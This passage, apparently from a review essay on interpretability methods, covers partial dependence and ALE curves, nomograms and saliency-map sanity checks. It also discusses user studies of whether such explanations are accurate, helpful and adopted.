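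These errors compare each curve with its own true curve, and the two true curves differ. Here, the true partial dependence curve for x₁ is a straight line. The true accumulated local effects curve is x₁ + 0.45x₁², apart from a constant, because cases with a high x₁ also tend to have a high x₂, which makes the slope steeper. Apley discussed a similar formula, x₁x₂, and thought it unclear which curve is more meaningful, since neither input's effect makes much sense without the other.

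*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a 2026 survey, recommends partial dependence and individual curves for independent inputs and accumulated local effects for correlated ones. But both partial dependence and accumulated local effects can hide an input's effect even when the inputs are independent, as they are in Goldstein and colleagues' formula with opposite slopes. There, the accumulated local effects of x₂ are as flat as its partial dependence because the positive and negative differences cancel within every interval.

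Individual curves reveal the opposite slopes but, like partial dependence, extend into regions with no data. Goldstein and colleagues therefore put a dot on each curve at the case's actual value. They used this on a neural network that rated about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many wines low in alcohol, the predicted rating fell as pH increased and then began to rise, but the rising part had no dots. They concluded that the network had probably carried over the upward trend from the stronger wines.

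## Whether the pictures were accurate, helpful and adopted

In Goldstein and colleagues' wine curves, a stretch without dots shows that no real wine has those values. Most of the other pictures don't show where data is missing, so a careful user has to test them. The easiest test is to recompute some predictions from the picture. The user can then remove whatever looks unimportant, redraw the picture for a retrained or scrambled model, and finally check whether people make better decisions with the picture than without it.

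### Recomputing predictions

A user can check a nomogram against its model by picking some cases at random, working out each prediction from the chart alone and comparing it with the model's own. In Van Belle and colleagues' counts, agreement ranged from 41% to 100%. Even if chart and model agree on all of 100 sampled cases, they could still disagree on about 3% of cases in general.

Orange's *Nomogram*, a help page for a free data mining program from the University of Ljubljana, calculates the chance that an adult man in first class died on the Titanic. It gives a total of −0.36 and a probability of about 53%. On Možina and colleagues' chart, after reversing the signs to predict death instead of survival, the man's total is −0.63, which also corresponds to 53%. The probability is therefore right, but a reader who took −0.36 for log odds, the program's default scale, would get 59%. Either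 somebody swapped the 3 and the 6, or the total is on a scale where the largest score, 1.74, counts as 1.

A map of decision regions matches the model's predictions at every point it shows, because each point's colour is the model's prediction. Readers can't check Tzeng and Ma's drawing this way, because they can't work out the network's output from the sizes of the circles and lines.

### Removing what looks unimportant

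If the picture is accurate, the model should do nearly as well without an input that has a short scale or a small circle. This test also needs a comparison in which the same number of inputs are removed at random, because many models have more inputs than they need.

As with Tzeng and Ma's error curves, it matters whether the user retrains the model after removing an input. Štrumbelj and Kononenko built a data set where the class is 1 if A1 is above 0.5, A2 is above 0.7 or A3 is below 0.4. A4 and A5 were copies of A1 and A2. A neural network and a set of bagged trees predicted the class equally well, but the network used both the originals and the copies, while the trees used only one of each pair. Holding A4 at its average would therefore change the network's predictions, although a network retrained without A4 would predict almost as well.

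The user should also remove the inputs that look unnecessary, both one at a time and all together, in case some are copies of each other.

### Retraining and scrambling the model

Retraining the model on a fresh resample and redrawing the picture shows which features of the picture were due to chance in one training run. Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013), in *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, used retraining to judge single predictions. They trained 50 models on resamples, summed the squared differences between each model's class probabilities and the original ones, and averaged the sums. If the original model gave a patient probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two classes, and two new models gave 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.6 and 0.4, the result would be (0.02 + 0.08)/2 = 0.05. An analyst who has trained those 50 models can redraw the picture from each of them with little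 extra work.

A harsher test is to break the model on purpose. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by how much it matters for a network's prediction. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map after each step. In a second test, they trained the network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If a map looks the same for the original network and the broken one, it can't be showing what the original learned.

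Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that requires no model or training. The plain gradient, which measures how much the prediction changes when a pixel changes slightly, passed both tests.

Some methods gave a mixed result that shows why judging a map by eye is unreliable. One of them multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is background and 1 is part of a handwritten digit, and a scrambled network has the gradients 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.2. The products are 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.2, so the digit stands out even though the gradients are random. In the experiments, a viewer could still make out a bird after several blocks of the network had been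 scrambled, but the signs of the map's values no longer had any relation to the original ones.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good map for the trained network and a meaningless map for the random one may both highlight it, because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed too. Failing the test on one data set is thus a reason to try another before rejecting the method. Even a method that passes can produce maps that change with the weights but misrepresent them.

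The same test, replacing a model's learned parameters with random ones, shows which features of the early pictures depend on what the model learned. Random coefficients would give a nomogram quite different scales, and random trees would give a different map of regions. Every case on Hamel's map would stay where it was. Tzeng and Ma's formulas, as printed, ignore the output weights, which Adebayo and colleagues randomized first, so randomizing those weights would not change the formulas' results.

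| Check | Rao and Potts | Jakulin and colleagues | Tzeng and Ma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute predictions | Automatic, since the map shows the vote | By derivation, for kernels that split by input; later counted by Van Belle and colleagues | Impossible from the drawing |
| Remove what looks unimportant | No | Later, by Cho and colleagues | Yes, hidden units and inputs |
| Retrain or scramble | No | Later, by Van Belle and colleagues, with other settings | Partly, with networks of other sizes |
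| Test on readers | No | No | No |

The empty bottom row was normal for the time. Authors usually showed a few examples and left readers to judge whether the pictures were helpful.

### An oncologist's agreement

Instead of running an experiment, people often start by showing the picture to an expert. Kononenko's laboratory built a system for the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana that predicted whether breast cancer would return within 20 years, using data on 1,023 patients. It explained each prediction by showing how much each input contributed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko reported that an oncologist agreed with the direction and size of the contributions in 95% of cases, and that the explanations increased oncologists' trust in the model.

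This is encouraging for the whole system, but it is weak evidence that the explanation matched the model. The oncologist compared the explanation with medical knowledge, so a program that ignored the model and printed the textbook effect of every risk factor might have scored even higher. If the model had learned something false, an accurate explanation would show it, and the oncologist ought to disagree. Fidelity to the model and agreement with medical knowledge can conflict, as in Cho and colleagues' kidney chart, which was exact but contradicted medical belief about blood pressure.

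An expert could still provide a useful test if some of the explanations were fakes. Researchers could show the oncologist contributions from a different patient, or from a model trained on shuffled outcomes, without saying which ones were fake. If agreement with the fakes stayed near 95%, the oncologist's agreement would not be evidence that the real explanations were accurate. A sharp drop would show that the real explanations contained at least something specific to the patient and the model.

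One can argue that fidelity is the wrong standard for pictures used to find errors. Tzeng and Ma's plot of uncertain cases revealed a gap in the training examples, and Rauber and colleagues' map of house numbers led to a more accurate network, though both pictures were far from complete. In both cases, the user could confirm by other means what the picture led them to suspect.

The reply is correct but limited. An incomplete picture will miss some errors, which does no harm unless the user assumes the model has no errors because the picture shows none. But a picture that stays the same when the model changes can't reveal an error in the model, however helpful it looks. Regulators also need more than hunches, as do patients deciding on a treatment.

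### Predicting crickets and dead insects

Štrumbelj and Kononenko ran an experiment with ordinary users, 122 computer science students. The students saw seven solved cases and had eight minutes to predict four new ones with pencil and paper. In one task, they predicted how often a cricket chirps, which depended on temperature but not on humidity or the cricket's length. In the other, they predicted the percentage of insects killed, which depended on the type and amount of insecticide but not on temperature. For the second set of cases they attempted, the students also saw how much each input had contributed to each solved answer.

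In both tasks, every group of students predicted better with the contributions, but the size of the gain varied a lot. Among the 56 students who did the same task twice, the average rank of the errors (lower is better) fell from 36 to 20 in the cricket task, but only from 29.5 to 26.5 in the insect task. This is probably because the cricket explanations always gave two of the three inputs a contribution of zero, so students could ignore those and fit a line to temperature. In the insect task, they still had two inputs to combine.

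The contributions always came with the second set, so the students had already practised by then. The other 66 students got a different task the second time, so they couldn't just remember the answers, but they had still spent eight minutes on a puzzle of the same kind. Štrumbelj and Kononenko thought practice was unlikely to matter with such simple tasks. Giving half of the students the contributions with the first set instead would have shown whether it did.

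Experiments like this also need a placebo, such as random explanations. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people used explanations to pick the more accurate of two black-box models. Those who got random explanations were still right 54.8% of the time in the raw results, although the order of the two models was random. Without a placebo, a score slightly above 50% can't be credited to an explanation. The simplest explainer in the experiment, a form of linear regression, worked best.

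### One bedroom, three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a simple additive model. The model had either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its coefficients and prediction or only the prediction. The rounded predictions were the same in all versions except for one unusual apartment, so differences in behaviour must have come from the display.

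People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-input black-box model followed that model's, even though most people would have done better on typical apartments by copying the model's prediction than by adjusting it.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted far too high a price. People who could see the coefficients corrected this less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got the same result from 750 new participants after dividing the prices by ten, so New York's unusual prices did not cause the result.

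The model lacks an interaction between bathrooms and bedrooms, a problem like the one with women in third class on the Titanic chart. The coefficients showed everything the model did, so readers could have seen that nothing in the formula would stop extra bathrooms from raising a flat's predicted price. Hardly any seem to have noticed, which suggests that a fully accurate picture can leave readers no better at spotting where a model goes wrong.

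The later experiments suggest two remedies. When people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the coefficients became better at correcting its mistakes. When a note pointed out the odd apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the problem to information overload, which would explain why the people who saw all eight coefficients had the most trouble. A clinic that uses nomograms could easily adopt both remedies by asking doctors for an estimate first and flagging patients with unusual combinations of values.

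These participants were members of the public reading a column of numbers. Doctors who use the same nomogram every week might do better.

### Data scientists and a spike at 38

Professionals also had trouble. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use one of two tools on census data about income. One drew the curves of an additive model, the same kind of effect functions that a nomogram shows. The other drew SHAP values for boosted trees.

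Kaur and colleagues planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so predicted income jumped at 38.

| Fault or problem | Data scientists who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| False ages of 38 | 4 |
| Three names for the same group of federal workers | 1 |
| Education recorded twice | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
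| Model trained on data from 1994 | 10 |
| Too few errors to suggest how to improve the model | 8 |

The two problems that most people noticed could be found with little help from the plots. The first four problems affected the plots directly, and the data scientists spotted them in only 11 of 44 chances, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any expression of doubt as success. Yet participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 but rationalized it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

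In a survey of 197 people with experience in machine learning, only 1.9% could accurately describe the score axis of the curves for single inputs, and nearly half did not know what it meant or got it wrong. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% could accurately describe the axis. People who used the additive model read its plots more accurately, and with less effort, than people who used SHAP read SHAP's. This favours the older kind of picture, although the tools explained different models.

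Kaur and colleagues rearranged the names of the inputs for about half of the participants, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were just as willing to put it into use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model as more ready for use than not. People with more experience of machine learning, and people who read the plots more accurately, gave lower ratings.

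Kaur et al. (2024) later drew a similar conclusion from several studies of practitioners and lay users: people misuse such tools and trust them too much, and the extra information doesn't lead them to judge the model accurately. These findings show that having a plot was not enough, but not that plots made the planted faults harder to find, because Kaur and colleagues had no group working without a tool. The evidence about the three early methods is also indirect, since no participant in these experiments used a nomogram for a support vector machine, a map of bagged trees or a data-driven drawing of a network. Recent work on forests by Sondag and colleagues tested readers directly, but only two of them.

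### What became of the three approaches

The early methods came from communities with different aims. Rao was a biostatistician, and Potts worked at SAS Institute, which sells statistical software. Jakulin and several of his colleagues belonged to the artificial intelligence group in Ljubljana, which had long worked with doctors. Tzeng and Ma were visualisation researchers at the University of California, Davis, where researchers routinely visualised head scans.

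The later influence of the Ljubljana work is the easiest to trace. Kononenko's laboratory, in the same faculty, moved from charts for particular models to a method for any model. Besides the cancer system, Kononenko and colleagues list uses in predicting stress on the wall of the carotid artery and the economic results of businesses. SHAP later incorporated the laboratory's sampling method, and its software was one of the two tools that Kaur and colleagues tested. Much of this influence therefore came through explanations of single predictions, which cannot be printed as a chart.

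The additive curves have also remained in use on their own. According to Kaur and colleagues, Fred Hohman and others designed an interactive display for additive models in 2019 and found that interactivity was important for data scientists' understanding and satisfaction.

Later methods for drawing deep networks, such as saliency maps and attribution graphs, resemble Tzeng and Ma's in showing how the network responds to chosen data, but they could easily have arisen without it. Researchers have mostly given up drawing all the weights. Tzeng and Ma's diagram, with a circle for every input and hidden unit, would be unusable for a network with millions of units.

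Rao and Potts's map was later used less as a display, because few problems have only two inputs. Small maps of decision regions are still a natural way to teach how classifiers differ, but analysts of forests fitted to real data turned to importance charts and proximity maps.

### Nomograms in clinics and in Orange

Cancer clinics were using nomograms daily by 2004, and developers still write software for them, such as Sufriyana and Su's 2025 package. Doctors who use Harrell's kind of nomogram are usually reading a regression model, either logistic or for survival times, and support vector machines have done little to change that.

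Orange shows the same preference. Jakulin's post *Nomograms* says Orange produced both of the post's charts, including the one with curves for a sick horse's temperature and pulse. So the program could draw nonlinear effects by 2006. In 2017, Ajda's *Nomogram* announced a nomogram for logistic regression and naive Bayes as a new addition to Orange. Orange's help page lists only those two models, with curves available only for logistic regression.

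In the newer, interactive chart, the user drags a dot along each scale or supplies a case from a data table, and the program adds up the points. With several classes, the probabilities may not add up to 1 unless the user asks for that. An input with an unknown value gets 0 points, and the help page has no warning that this is exact only for naive Bayes.

The pictures are now easy to use, but they still have the old fault. In Ajda's example, a logistic regression for the Titanic, moving the dot from male to female lowers the chance of dying from 89% to 43%. Those figures fit an adult in third class, but in the inquiry's records, 54% of the women and girls in third class died. A user who drags the dot gets an immediate, precise answer and no sign that the model leaves out the interaction between sex and class.

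### Reasons for the decline

The researchers themselves noted that weight diagrams became unreadable in large networks, maps of regions were hard to extend beyond two inputs, and nomograms were clumsy for showing interactions. They also noted that each method worked for only one kind of model.

These explain why researchers designed replacements. They may also explain why analysts stopped using the originals, or never started, but that is a guess, because nobody appears to have asked the analysts.

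Available software may have affected adoption more than any of these objections did. Garson's method came last in Olden and colleagues' comparison, but anyone can still run it in R. Harrell's nomograms and SHAP also come as free packages. Some of Kaur and colleagues' participants said they trusted a tool because it was public and popular, including one who admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were. If people choose methods that way, a maintained program can keep a flawed picture in use for decades, and a good picture is unlikely to catch on without one.

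The number of inputs probably mattered too. Clinical charts seldom need more than about ten, and ten scales fit comfortably on one page. A spam filter with 82 inputs had too many to show in a diagram in 2005, and later models had far more.

The absence of support vector machines from Orange's current help page is harder to explain. Machines with the usual radial kernel have no exact nomogram, which would be a good reason to leave them out, but linear machines do have one, and it takes hardly more work to draw than a nomogram for logistic regression. The developers may have seen little demand for it, or may never have rewritten that part of the program.
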